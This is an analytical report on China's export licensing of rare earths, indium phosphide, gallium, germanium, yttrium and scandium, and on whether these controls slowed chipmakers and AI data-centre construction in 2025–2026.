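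The foreign-made goods on the list are magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets, which are blocks of metal from which chipmakers knock atoms loose to coat a wafer. The list does not include gallium, germanium or indium. It also omits yttrium oxide, which coats the inside of etching chambers, although exporting it from China still requires a licence under the April controls.

MOFCOM would "in principle" refuse permits for foreign military users, companies on its lists, and subsidiaries in which those companies hold 50% or more. It would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment and materials those chips require. Nanometre figures label generations of chipmaking, and today's accelerators all use generations well below 14. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes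 that these thresholds nearly match those in US controls on China, though the US threshold for memory is 128 layers. Layer counts describe flash storage, and the notice doesn't clearly cover high-bandwidth memory, which is a different kind of chip.

The same clause requires case-by-case review of exports for the research and development of AI "with potential military uses". The notice does not define that phrase, so officials could apply the clause to every leading AI developer or to none. The broad reading is possible because a general-purpose language model can summarise intelligence reports or find flaws in an enemy's software. Officials could also refuse these exports outright, since the preceding clause requires them to refuse exports that might improve military potential. But the AI clause refers to research and development, so a data centre that only runs finished models is arguably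 outside it.

AI developers would rarely apply for these permits. Most applicants would make motors, disk drives or sputtering targets, and they would have to find out what AI models their customers' customers were training.

### What the truce suspended

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025 and agreed a trade truce. China suspended the six October announcements from 7 November and the ban on mineral sales to the United States from 9 November. Most of the October rules had not yet taken effect. The only part of Notice 61 that applied immediately, which covered re-exports of Chinese-made items, lasted 29 days.

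According to the White House, China would also issue general licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA na disputa* (2026) reports that in return Washington held off several tariffs, including an extra 100% due that month. Washington also paused its rule on subsidiaries.

The truce left the licensing system in place. Exporters still need permits for gallium, germanium, indium, tungsten and the seven rare earths added in April 2025, wherever the buyer is. Of the two main clauses in the December 2024 announcement, China suspended only the one that restricts particular minerals. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, confirms that the other, which bans dual-use exports to American military users, stayed in force.

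Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026. On 9 November MOFCOM extended the pause on the October rules to 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November the ministry extended the pause on the ban on exports to the US to 27 January.

Relations were already worsening when MOFCOM announced the second extension. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes new American limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips through overseas data centres, which China said violated understandings between the two leaders. The next day, according to VOA (2026), the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

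As of early December, both expiry dates were unchanged. China's newest control will require exporters to get licences from 29 December for certain legged robots and related software, including systems for collecting data and training models, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026).

### Lists of countries and companies

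During the truce, China shifted towards restricting particular buyers. On 6 January 2026 it banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users and for any purpose that could strengthen Japan's military. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had said that Japan would defend Taiwan if it were attacked. In February MOFCOM put 20 Japanese organisations on its control list, which prohibits dual-use sales to them, and another 20 on a watch list. Exporters selling to a watch-listed company can't use general licences and must submit a risk assessment. TDK, a major magnet maker, is on the watch list.

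Civilian buyers in Japan seem to have suffered too. China shipped no terbium to Japan between January and August 2026, compared with 20 tonnes a year earlier, according to customs data in Mining Weekly's *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (2026), a Reuters report. China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) reports that Japan was still China's second-largest rare-earth customer by weight in June. Most of that tonnage was presumably cheaper material that the April controls don't cover.

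On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, the memory-chip maker ChangXin and others to its list of "Chinese military companies". Two weeks later China put ten American companies on its control list. Eight work in defence, and the other two are MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth, which is building a magnet supply chain. *China Hits Back*, by the Chinese price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market, argues that the listing cuts both off from Chinese processing chemicals and technical help. If so, it slows two companies that are trying to replace Chinese supply.

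China has added European organisations to its export control list twice. In April it listed seven defence-related organisations for what it called arms sales to, or collusion with, Taiwan. On 24 July it listed 14 more, a day after the European Union had sanctioned 14 mainland Chinese and Hong Kong companies over Russia. This time a MOFCOM spokesperson openly linked the listing to those sanctions, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026).

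The July list originated in the Ukraine war, but it also matters for AI hardware because it includes InPACT, a French maker of indium phosphide substrates, and III-V Lab, a French laboratory that develops compound semiconductors. SMM's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026) says the listings cut these organisations off from raw materials of Chinese origin. Foreign companies may not pass such materials on to them either.

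On 7 April 2026, the State Council (China's cabinet) broadened the government's powers to retaliate by issuing the Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security. They authorise countermeasures against foreign countries and organisations that officials judge a risk to Chinese supply chains. International Business Times UK's *China Expands Rare Earth Controls, Raising Fresh Concerns* describes the resulting conflict for multinationals between Western rules that require them to document where their materials come from and Chinese security and data rules that may forbid their suppliers to tell them.

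### Getting a licence, and getting the goods

The end-user paperwork can be demanding. Sanderson reports that German carmakers had to promise in a letter, for every batch of magnets, that no military would use them. Officials asked some applicants for detailed product designs, according to *Trump pledge of quick China magnet flows has yet to materialize*, a 2025 Bloomberg article. Sanderson argues that these forms give Beijing a better understanding of Western dependence than Western companies have. That seems plausible, since a carmaker often knows its direct suppliers but not who supplies them.

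Chinese exporters also struggle with the rules. Reuters reviewed companies' public questions to MOFCOM about export controls and found 43 from 2019 to 2024 and 135 in 2025 alone. Makers of pill boxes and printed billboards asked whether a small magnet made their product a controlled item. The replies were formulaic, and none confirmed whether a given product needed a licence. About 16% of the 2025 messages were complaints, including some about delayed shipments.

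The ministry's recruitment documents for 2026 list 45 posts that could involve export-control work, compared with 11 in both 2022 and 2023. Since 1 July 2026, anyone can report suspected violations, such as rerouting minerals through a third country, and those who give their names may receive a reward, according to Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026).

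A licence doesn't guarantee delivery. In mid-2025 about half of Toyota's American suppliers had licences but were still waiting for the material, though transport caused some of the delay. By September 2026 some Chinese companies were refusing to ship rare earths to American customers. Reuters's sources said some suppliers feared that a customer would resell the material to a banned user. They said others stopped shipping after China sanctioned the Responsible Business Alliance, an American supply-chain monitor, in August, because they worried that Beijing would punish them for cooperating with a mineral-auditing programme connected to the alliance. Reuters could not establish how many suppliers had refused, so the practice may be rare. When a supplier refuses, the shipment stops without any official refusal, so the buyer has no government decision to appeal against.

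The timing of approvals also seems linked to diplomatic events. China sent no yttrium to the United States for two months, then 27 tonnes in July 2026. Some American companies had waited more than six months for licences when China issued several together, a few weeks before Xi's September visit to Washington.

### Security, industry or leverage?

China officially justifies the controls by saying that these materials have military uses and that foreign companies have been passing them to armed forces. In a Q&A that SMM republished, MOFCOM said such transfers had harmed Chinese security and undermined non-proliferation, and called such export controls normal international practice. The argument has some merit, since samarium magnets go into missiles and the United States controls dual-use goods on similar grounds. Li Xing, a professor in Guangzhou, told Reuters that China had learned to use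 this kind of leverage from the West, above all the United States.

Critics see the controls as coercion. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a Beijing-based consultant, described the apparatus to Reuters as "designed to weaponize chokepoints". Sanderson puts more weight on industrial policy. After the April 2025 controls, exports of finished magnets recovered and ended the year higher than in 2024, while exports of the controlled raw materials fell. Bloomberg Government's *US Rare Earth Buyers Still See China Curbs Despite Trump Deal* (2025) found the same pattern two months into the truce, when American buyers were receiving magnets but not the ingredients for making them. A policy aimed only at foreign armies would be unlikely to favour magnets, because weapons makers can use them directly.

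China's choices about what to suspend help distinguish these motives. It has never offered to lift the ban on American military users or the April licensing requirements, which suggests that it values them for security, industry or the information they provide. It gave up the October rules within a month in exchange for tariff relief, as one would expect if they were meant for bargaining.

Officials also bargain over the permanent licences, or at least over how quickly they approve them. In October 2026 a MOFCOM spokesperson said China was ready to keep easing rare-earth licences for Europe, and that he hoped Europe would in turn help resolve pending dual-use licence cases involving Chinese companies (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026).

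## Did controls on indium phosphide slow AI data centres?

China's licensing of indium phosphide is the most direct test so far of a mineral control on AI hardware. Data centres are a main use for the material, only a few companies make the wafers, and one of the two largest makes most of its wafers in China and publishes its sales every quarter. Its accounts leave little doubt that licensing held back exports for much of 2025 and early 2026. It is much harder to tell whether this delayed the opening of any data centre, because demand for indium phosphide lasers was outgrowing the industry's capacity anyway.

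### From indium to a cluster

Raw indium is 95% to 99% pure, and laser makers need 99.9999%. *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Japanese companies such as Dowa and JX dominate the last stage of purification but buy almost all their raw indium from China. Crystal growers combine the purified metal with phosphorus, grow a single crystal, then slice and polish it into substrates. Manufacturers then deposit the thin layers that will emit light, a step called epitaxy. Laser makers, above all the American companies Lumentum and Coherent, turn the layered wafers into chips. Assemblers build these into transceivers, which operators plug into the switches that connect a cluster's accelerators.

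Japan's Sumitomo Electric and AXT together make nearly 80% of the world's substrates, and JX Advanced Metals makes another 10% or so, according to a June 2026 Reuters report by Chen and Mo. AXT is based in California but makes most of its substrates in China through a Beijing subsidiary, Tongmei. AXT is Coherent's main supplier, while Lumentum buys mostly from Sumitomo and JX.

The February 2025 control covers indium phosphide but not indium metal, so it applies to AXT's exports from China, while AXT's Japanese rivals can still buy Chinese indium without a licence. That access may be becoming more restricted. In *China tightens indium metal's export scrutiny as AI demand increases*, Reuters described a European buyer who this year had to tell Chinese customs about end users for the first time, though it found no blocked shipments.

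Controlling indium metal as well would probably add little pressure, because substrates use so little of it. Zhou estimates world substrate capacity for 2026 at the equivalent of about 750,000 two-inch wafers. At a typical thickness of 0.35 millimetres, those wafers would contain about two tonnes of indium, a small fraction of what Japan alone produces.

### AXT's sales under licensing

The table shows AXT's indium phosphide business, starting before the export control. The figures come from AXT's earnings calls and from reports of its results, mainly in the trade magazine Semiconductor Today. AXT gives its backlog (unfilled orders) when it announces results, some weeks after the quarter ends.

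| Quarter | Indium phosphide revenue | Backlog | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | $7.7m | – | No control |
| Q3 2024 | $6.8m | – | No control |
| Q4 2024 | $9.1m | – | No control |
| Q1 2025 | $3.8m | – | Exports stop on 4 February |
| Q2 2025 | $3.6m | Over $10m, with gallium arsenide | First permit in late June |
| Q3 2025 | $13.1m | Over $49m | Permits for several large orders |
| Q4 2025 | $8.0m | Over $60m | Few permits; revenue warning in January 2026 |
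| Q1 2026 | $13.6m | Over $100m | Slightly more permits than expected |
| Q2 2026 | $30.7m | Well over $100m | New approvals from late May |
| Q3 2026 | $54.3m | Over $500m | Backlog includes multiyear agreements |

The control stopped exports completely at first. AXT said on its May 2025 investor call that it had shipped nothing abroad since 4 February, and that China's commerce ministry had not opened its application portal until April. The first permit came in late June, and AXT exported nearly $700,000 of wafers before the quarter ended, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q2 revenue constrained by slower-than-expected China export permitting* (2025). By then, foreign customers had gone almost five months without a delivery from AXT's Chinese plants.

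In February 2025, AXT predicted that the control would delay $4 million to $5 million of first-quarter sales, according to Quartr's *AXT (AXTI) Q4 2024 earnings summary*. Sales then fell by $5.3 million, close to the forecast, so AXT probably understood the cause.

Once permits arrived, revenue more than tripled in a quarter, and AXT said that nearly all the growth came from outside China. The ministry was taking about 60 business days per application. Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q3 revenue far exceeds guidance, after China export licenses granted* (2025) reports that AXT expected $20 million of total revenue the following quarter from orders that already had permits or didn't need them, and hoped for another $7 million to $10 million if permits came in time.

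The controls mostly did not slow AI data centres. In January 2026 AXT warned that its revenue would fall short because China's commerce ministry had issued fewer indium phosphide export permits than expected. Revenue came to $23.0 million. Only about $3 million of the hoped-for sales went through, leaving a shortfall of $4 million to $7 million.

The February 2026 call gives a larger estimate. An analyst asked whether AXT could have sold about $20 million of indium phosphide a quarter, roughly its capacity at the time, if it had had the permits, and the chief executive, Morris Young, said yes. On that basis, licensing cost AXT $12 million in sales in one quarter, or 60% of what it could have sold. Young also said that finished and nearly finished wafers were waiting in the factory for export permits. But AXT's total inventory grew by only about $4 million that quarter, which fits the smaller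 estimate better. If AXT could have sold $12 million more, it had probably not yet made many of those wafers.

AXT's mix of customers also changed in a way that weak demand would not explain. Two customers each accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in the third quarter, and none did in the fourth, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026). North America's share of revenue fell to 1%, from 10% a year earlier. Many wafers go to Asian factories first and reach the United States inside finished equipment, so this fall doesn't show how much supply American data centres lost.

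AXT had no clear idea why some export permit applications succeeded and others stalled. Tim Bettles, its head of business development, told investors that the process was not transparent and that politics probably played a part. The company had just received its first refusals, with instructions to resubmit with more information. Each permit lasts six months, so a customer can't use one approval to secure several years of supply.

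### Record sales while licensing continued

The ministry began approving a new batch of exports in late May 2026, soon after American officials raised the problem in trade talks. *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026) reported that suppliers considered the relief limited. AXT nevertheless sold $30.7 million of indium phosphide that quarter, against a forecast of just over $17 million.

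Despite these sales, licensing was evidently still delaying some of AXT's exports. China accounted for more than half of AXT's total revenue in the quarter, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* (2026), and sales within China need no permit. AXT's sales outside China, across all products, were therefore less than $23.8 million. In July the company said third-quarter revenue could be significantly higher than forecast if permits arrived for orders it already had the stock to fill.

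In 2025 AXT had spare capacity, so a missing export permit often meant that nobody got a wafer. By mid-2026, though, it had more orders than it could fill, and a wafer that couldn't leave China could go to a Chinese laser maker instead. Young described Chinese investment in this business as serving the global market, so some of those lasers may end up in American data centres inside Chinese transceivers. In that case the control gives Chinese laser makers an advantage over Coherent without greatly reducing the world's supply of lasers.

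Rising prices also made revenue grow faster than the volume of wafers sold. Chen and Mo report that the average price of a six-inch wafer has risen by 250% since the control began, to $5,000. AXT's third-quarter revenue from indium phosphide was six times its level before the control. If all its prices had risen by 250%, it would have sold only 1.7 times as much material as before. The actual increase in volume was probably larger, since AXT still sold mostly three-inch and four-inch wafers at the start of 2026, and their prices may have risen less.

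AXT's backlog is good evidence that buyers were worried about future supply, and weaker evidence of how many wafers they lacked at the time. It passed $500 million in October 2026, but Mukherjee notes in *Should You Buy, Sell or Hold AXTI Stock* that this figure combines multiyear agreements with shorter contracts and one-off orders. Much of it is for wafers that customers don't expect until 2027 or later. Some customers were also building up stocks, as AXT suspected.

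### Would lasers have run short anyway?

Indium phosphide substrates would almost certainly have run short even without China's export control. In February 2025, soon after the control took effect, AXT expected the indium phosphide market to grow by about 20% that year. Semiconductor Today's *AXT's revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export permits* (2026) reports that by May 2026 AXT's Morris Young was telling investors the substrate market would become four to six times as large within three to five years. That implies annual growth of 32% to 82%. A new substrate plant usually takes two or three years to start production, so an industry that had planned for 20% growth was going to fall behind demand.

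Lumentum's experience also suggests that demand caused the shortage. In July 2026 its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said its indium phosphide factories were shipping over 30% less than customers wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*. Konrad Wang of the research firm SemiAnalysis told Reuters that Lumentum had sold out until 2028 despite quadrupling its output. A company short of substrates could hardly have expanded that fast. Lumentum also gets most of its substrates from suppliers that the control doesn't cover, and Sumitomo told Reuters that the Chinese controls had not affected its production.

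Lumentum is an imperfect comparison, however, because buyers who can't get AXT's wafers turn to the same Japanese suppliers. LandMark Optoelectronics, a Taiwanese epitaxy company that had suffered from AXT's permit delays, signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo in April 2026. A source in the Chinese industry told Reuters that Sumitomo uses much of its output itself, which leaves less for other buyers. Licensing could therefore have hurt Lumentum even if none of its own deliveries needed a Chinese permit.

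Coherent is the large laser maker that licensing was most likely to hurt, since it relies mainly on AXT for substrates. It called indium phosphide capacity the "primary constraint" on its transceiver business. That could refer to the substrates it buys or to its own production lines, and Chinese licences affect only the substrates. Its chief executive went to Beijing partly to raise licensing, so the company clearly thought it was a serious problem. But Coherent was also doubling production at its Texas plant in 2026 and planned to more than double it again by the end of 2027, which it wouldn't need to do if permits were its only problem.

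Nvidia's spending suggests that laser production was the more expensive bottleneck to relieve. In March 2026 the company announced investments of $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, along with large purchase commitments and rights to future capacity. AXT expected to double its substrate capacity during 2026 for $30 million to $40 million. Nvidia's money will pay for more than indium phosphide, but if only substrates had been in short supply, a far smaller investment would have done much to ease the shortage.

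Estimates of the overall shortage vary widely. Zhou, partly citing the consultancy Yole, puts demand for 2026 at 2.6 million to 3 million two-inch wafers, with more than 70% of it unmet. For 2025, Zhou gives demand of 2 million and supply of 600,000. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Hurlston's, since a laser maker couldn't meet anywhere near 70% of its orders if the whole industry had less than a third of the substrates it needed. Zhou also says that Chinese producers other than Tongmei supply less than 10% of the world's substrates, but gives one of them a capacity of 150,000 wafers a year, which is a fifth of the supposed world supply. The shortage was real, but Zhou's estimate of more than 70% is probably much too high.

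In October 2025, almost nine months after the control began, AXT described its indium phosphide prices as stable, with increases only for some high-end products. If AXT's prices were typical, most of the 250% price increase must have come later, so the export stop of early 2025 was not the main cause. The timing doesn't show whether demand or licensing drove the later increase, because permits became scarce again in the same months that AI orders surged.

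Higher prices alone would not have stopped anyone from building a data centre. A six-inch wafer has room for about 140,000 lasers measuring 0.25 by 0.5 millimetres, so an extra $3,570 per wafer adds 2.5 cents per laser. Even if only one laser in ten worked, a transceiver with eight lasers would cost about $2 more to make. Buyers were afraid of getting no wafers at all, so they began paying in advance. Lumentum agreed to pay AXT two deposits of $43.5 million to reserve capacity.

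*Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) reports that, by August, suppliers were saying China had eased some of its substrate controls but the shortage was still severe. The suppliers blamed the move to faster optical links. This suggests that most of the harm from licensing came before the summer of 2026 and that demand explains most of the shortage since.

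Licensing may still have contributed to that later shortage by slowing AXT's expansion. The company lost $18 million in 2025, when its factories were running below capacity, and Bettles said uncertainty about permits was the main obstacle to signing long-term supply agreements. With normal exports, AXT might have started building new capacity sooner, but it is unclear how much sooner, because the surge in AI orders had only just begun.

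### Did any cluster open late?

A convincing case that the controls slowed AI data centres would need evidence from every stage of the supply chain. It would have to show that an operator had accelerators, buildings and power ready but lacked transceivers, that the transceiver maker was short of lasers, and that the laser maker had free production lines but too few substrates. It would also have to show that AXT could have supplied those substrates with a permit. If a shortage of power or memory chips would have held up the same cluster anyway, the missing lasers caused no extra delay.

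If licensing is holding back clusters, accelerators should pile up in warehouses while operators wait for optical parts, and installations should speed up soon after China approves a large batch of permits. Quarterly figures for uninstalled accelerators would make this easy to check, but companies have little reason to publish them.

Chen and Mo trace the disruption as far as LandMark and VPEC, two Taiwanese companies that had trouble getting substrates because AXT's permits were delayed, but they name no data centre that opened late. Wang told them that indium phosphide was one of several bottlenecks together slowing construction of AI data centres. This is the informed opinion of someone who follows the industry closely, but Wang didn't estimate how much of the delay came from indium phosphide, let alone from the licences.

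The lack of reports naming a delayed cluster is only weak evidence that none was delayed. Operators don't like to disclose problems with their suppliers, and a shortage may have less visible effects than a late opening. For example, an operator could install fewer optical links than planned and accept a slower network.

AXT's figures give a rough upper limit on the supply lost to licensing in the worst period, from October 2025 to March 2026. AXT sold $21.6 million of indium phosphide in those two quarters, when its capacity was about $45 million. If it could have sold all $45 million, licensing would have removed 52% of its potential sales. AXT is the smaller of two companies that together make nearly 80% of the world's substrates, so its share is at most about 40%. The missing wafers would then have been at most about 21% of world supply.

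The delay formula used earlier gives about 31 days if AI builders lost the same 21% of their new compute for six months and compute would otherwise have tripled every year. This estimate is pushed up by its assumptions that nobody had stocks, that laser makers had enough production lines to use every missing wafer, and that none of the wafers would have gone to telecoms companies. A delay of a few days to a couple of weeks seems more likely, and there may have been none if something else was holding up the same clusters.

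## What have shortages of gallium, germanium and yttrium done to chipmakers?

Shortages of gallium, germanium and yttrium have raised prices enormously and stopped work at a few suppliers, but no large chipmaker is known to have cut output because of them. The clearest harm has been to companies that make protective coatings from yttrium, which are at least one step before chip factories in the supply chain.

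### Gallium's two markets

Before August 2023, traders kept gallium prices in China and Europe close together by buying where the metal was cheap and selling where it was expensive. Export licensing separated the two markets, so a surplus inside China now lowers the Chinese price without helping buyers elsewhere.

CSIS reports that the price of gallium in Rotterdam, a benchmark for buyers outside China, rose by over 43% within a month of China announcing its export controls. Some of that rise came from buyers stocking up before the controls began, but the price did not come back down, and China's average monthly exports fell markedly. By early 2024, gallium cost nearly twice as much outside China as inside. In May 2025, the Rotterdam price reached $687 a kilogram, more than 150% above its level before the controls. Chinese prices were falling at the time, partly because the country's solar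 industry had moved away from technologies that need gallium.

The price gap has since grown. In *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, the Chinese journalist 王 (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that by November 2026 gallium cost 12 times as much abroad as in China. Chinese producers would be very unlikely to pass up that profit if they were free to export.

Harm to chipmakers is much harder to find. When the controls began, leading chipmakers told investors to expect "no material impact". CSIS thought this complacent and warned in 2025 that production lines might soon suffer as companies used up their stocks. The closest case it cited to a failed delivery was that of Henkel, a German adhesives maker, which declared force majeure because of a shortage of antimony, another restricted metal. Force majeure excuses a company from contracts it can't fulfil. So far, the known effects for gallium are high prices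 and long waits for permits.

Some of the harm may be hard to trace to the shortages. The United States uses only about 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, but CSIS puts the total at up to 200 tonnes, including the gallium in imported wafers, magnets and LEDs. An American company would therefore mainly notice a gallium shortage through late deliveries of foreign parts, and might never learn the cause.

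### Germanium and optical fibre

China produced 68% of the world's germanium in 2024, far less than its share of gallium, so buyers have more places to turn.

A rise in the price of germanium would hardly affect the cost of a data centre's fibre. Even at $5,000 a kilogram, the germanium in a kilometre of standard fibre would cost about five cents, or 50 cents if the manufacturer wasted nine-tenths of what it bought. Fibre makers could still be in trouble if they couldn't get germanium at all, but none seems to have said that a lack of germanium stopped it from supplying a data centre.

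### Where China's yttrium went

The yttrium shortage has caused far more disruption than the shortages of gallium and germanium. Chipmakers need yttrium to coat etching chambers, and makers of jet engines and gas turbines need it too. China exported 333 tonnes of yttrium products to the United States in the eight months before the April 2025 controls and 17 tonnes in the eight months after, according to a February 2026 Reuters report in The Telegraph India. *The world is running out of yttrium* (Jacobs) puts American demand at about 470 tonnes a year, so the 17 tonnes would have covered about 5% of eight months' needs.

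Yttrium shipments have since been irregular. The Jakarta Post's *How obscure yttrium became a global flashpoint* (2026), by a Reuters columnist, describes a shipment of 60 tonnes in March 2026, apparently after the White House intervened for one large American company. According to 王, a company in this position was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month. Nothing arrived in May or June, and 29 tonnes arrived in July (27 according to another Reuters report). Together, the March and July shipments equal a little over two months of American demand.

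Japan's supply fell later and further. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan dropped from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026, according to Chinese customs data reported in the news site 凤凰网's *中国氧化钇1至9月对日出口降至18吨，较去年同期887吨骤减约98%* (2026). But China's total exports of the oxide fell by only 26%, to 934 tonnes, according to Sputnik's *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* (2026). By these figures, exports to all other countries rose from about 375 tonnes to 916 tonnes.

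| China's yttrium oxide exports, January–September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To Japan | 887 t | 18 t |
| To all other countries | about 375 t | 916 t |
| Total | about 1,262 t | 934 t |

China's exports of yttrium oxide to countries other than Japan more than doubled. Sputnik names Germany and South Korea among the countries that received more. Part of the increase is a recovery from 2025, when the new controls held up shipments to many countries. Still, China has redirected these exports in 2026 much more than it has cut them.

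South Korea's larger share matters for AI because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory there. Japan is more important as a supplier of coating materials, machines and electronic parts to chip factories, including those in other countries. A shortage in Japan can therefore affect AI hardware, but only through several other companies, each with its own stocks.

China loses little by withholding this much yttrium. The US Geological Survey puts world mine output at 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes a year. At the 2026 rate, China exports about 1,250 tonnes of the oxide a year, around a tenth of that output.

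### A price 125 times higher

The yttrium oxide prices below are per kilogram, and nearly all of them originally came from the price-reporting agency Argus. They are taken from SunSirs' *Critical Rare Earth Material* (2025), Jacobs, The Oregon Group's *Rare Earth prices surge as China keeps export restrictions* and 王.

| Date | Outside China | Inside China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $6 | – | – |
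| November 2025 | $270 | $7 | 39 |
| May 2026 | Nearly $1,100 | – | – |
| November 2026 | $1,150 | $9.14 | 126 |

Most of the rise in yttrium's price came before the summer of 2026. Between May and November the price outside China barely moved, which could mean that the shortage had stopped getting worse, or that hardly anyone was trading. Price gaps are smaller for other rare earths. Dysprosium costs about 20 times as much outside China as inside, and terbium about 8 times.

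Yttrium also has a third price, for material leaving a Chinese port, which was between $18 and $25 a kilogram in mid-December 2025, according to Argus' *Yttrium prices*. A buyer whose supplier had a licence could therefore pay less than a tenth of the European price. Most of the difference was a premium that went to whoever owned yttrium already outside China.

This helps explain why the European price stayed so high while exports to countries other than Japan were rising. Each licensed shipment goes to a declared user for a declared purpose, so little of it reaches the open market. Ramón Barúa, who runs the rare-earth company Aclara, thinks the yttrium now trading abroad probably left China before the controls. If so, the European price is for a shrinking leftover stock, and many licensed buyers pay far less.

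Buyers in Japan seem to be paying scarcity prices. The average price of Japan's yttrium oxide imports in September 2026 was 64 times the price a year earlier, according to finance ministry data that 王 cites.

Chipmakers can afford even $1,150 a kilogram. The coating on a square metre of an etching chamber contains about 500 grams of the powder, which would cost $575 at the European price and less than $5 at the Chinese one. If three-quarters of the powder missed the surface, the cost at the European price would rise to $2,300. Etching tools cost millions of dollars, and an idle one can hold up a whole production line.

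### Who has run short?

The clearest production stoppages are at North American coating companies. In February 2026, executives at two of them told Reuters that their companies had temporarily paused production because they were short of yttrium. One was turning away smaller and overseas customers to save material for larger ones, including engine makers. Another company in the same supply chain had run out and stopped selling products that contain yttrium oxide.

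These cases show that the material was physically unavailable, since no company would stop work over a price its customers were willing to pay. They are weaker evidence about chips, because the only customers Reuters identified were engine makers, and it found that neither engine nor chip production had suffered yet.

Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese metals company, planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into coating material for chipmaking machines in Fukuoka, and sell that back to China through an office it opened in Shenyang in April 2026. In August its president said it had no material to spare for exports to China, and that the new office might close if the shortage continued. No named company further down the chip supply chain has reported losing business because of the yttrium shortage, and the customers Mitsui Kinzoku cannot supply are in China. 王 expects Chinese coating companies to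 take over some of this work, if they can pass toolmakers' tests.

Companies further down the supply chain report worry but little damage. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, and IHI, which makes aircraft engine parts, said in autumn 2026 that production was unaffected for now. Kioxia is a useful test because its factories depend heavily on etching, which cuts deep holes through the hundreds of layers in modern flash memory.

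Its investment plans are further evidence of this. Kioxia and its American partner Sandisk plan to spend more than 5 trillion yen ($33 billion) on extra capacity, according to The Business Times' *Kioxia dismisses SK Hynix tie-up, vows to ease chip price rises* (2026). Kioxia's average price rose by 70% in the June quarter, after more than doubling in the previous one. The report attributes these increases to AI orders. At such prices, Kioxia would lose a lot of money if its etching tools stood idle.

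The industry had expected worse. In November 2025 a chip executive rated the severity of the yttrium shortage at nine out of ten, according to Jacobs. Richard Thurston, who runs Great Lakes Semiconductor, predicted more cautiously that delivery times would lengthen and costs would rise, even if no factory shut down immediately. Thurston's forecast looks more accurate so far.

Japanese companies used to mention rare earths in fewer than 40 stock-exchange filings a month. In May and June 2026 they mentioned them in nearly 200 filings, and in more than two-thirds of these they said that export controls were hurting their business or might do so later. But a company that lists a risk hasn't necessarily suffered a loss. *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*, a Reuters report in The Spokesman-Review, gives two examples. Asked about their warnings, the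 watchmaker Citizen said its production and earnings were unaffected, and Omron, which makes medical devices, said the effect was not significant.

A yttrium shortage could also affect AI through its electricity supply. Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah (2026), in *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI*, point out that many data centre developers are building their own gas-fired power plants because local grids can't supply enough electricity. The turbines in those plants need yttrium coatings. Turbine makers Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Siemens Energy both said in late 2025 that they were coping, so the shortage remains a risk to these plants but is not known to have delayed any.

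### Why the harm stopped at the coating makers

Stocks are the most important reason. Japan's basic policy is to hold about 60 days of strategic reserves, according to News On Japan's *Rare Earth Squeeze Threatens Japan's Factories*, though some companies hold more. Japan's yttrium oxide imports from all countries fell by about 70% in the first nine months of 2026, to 294 tonnes. With imports down that much, 60 days of reserves would have run out in late March.

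No general stoppage followed. If Japan normally uses as much yttrium as it imported in 2025, its companies had to make up for more than six months of normal use by the end of September, by drawing on stocks or using less. They may also have imported more than they needed in 2025, as buyers often do when they expect trouble. 凤凰网 quotes a large Japanese maker of electronic parts as saying it is using its stocks to keep production going.

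Rationing also protects chipmakers. When a coating company runs low on material, it serves its biggest customers first, so Kioxia or Samsung would come before a small workshop. Smaller buyers then bear most of the shortage, and they are less likely to issue statements about it. Some processors have also asked customers to supply their own raw material, according to Startmag's *This is how the West and China are waging war*, a summary of a Financial Times report. That favours companies with the money and contacts to find it.

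Chipmakers also need only small quantities of yttrium. At two kilograms of oxide per square metre, including waste, one tonne covers 500 square metres of chamber wall. Even the 18 tonnes that China sent to Japan would cover 9,000 square metres if all of it went to chipmaking.

Chinese rules may allow another way around the shortage. According to 王, guidance from China's commerce ministry lets companies export some finished coating powders without a licence, although the oxide needs one. Foreign coating shops could buy powder ready to spray, and the Japanese companies that used to make it would lose the business. The pauses in North America suggest that this route is more limited in practice, perhaps because toolmakers have to approve each new powder or because Chinese exporters are cautious.

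### Scandium

Scandium is the only other restricted metal that has drawn comparable warnings from chipmakers. It goes into components for 5G phones and base stations, and world output is a few tens of tonnes a year. American chipmakers told Reuters in February 2026 that new Chinese licences were arriving late. Many had bought scandium through other countries, but China requires applicants to name the final user. One American official suspected that China was targeting the chip industry.

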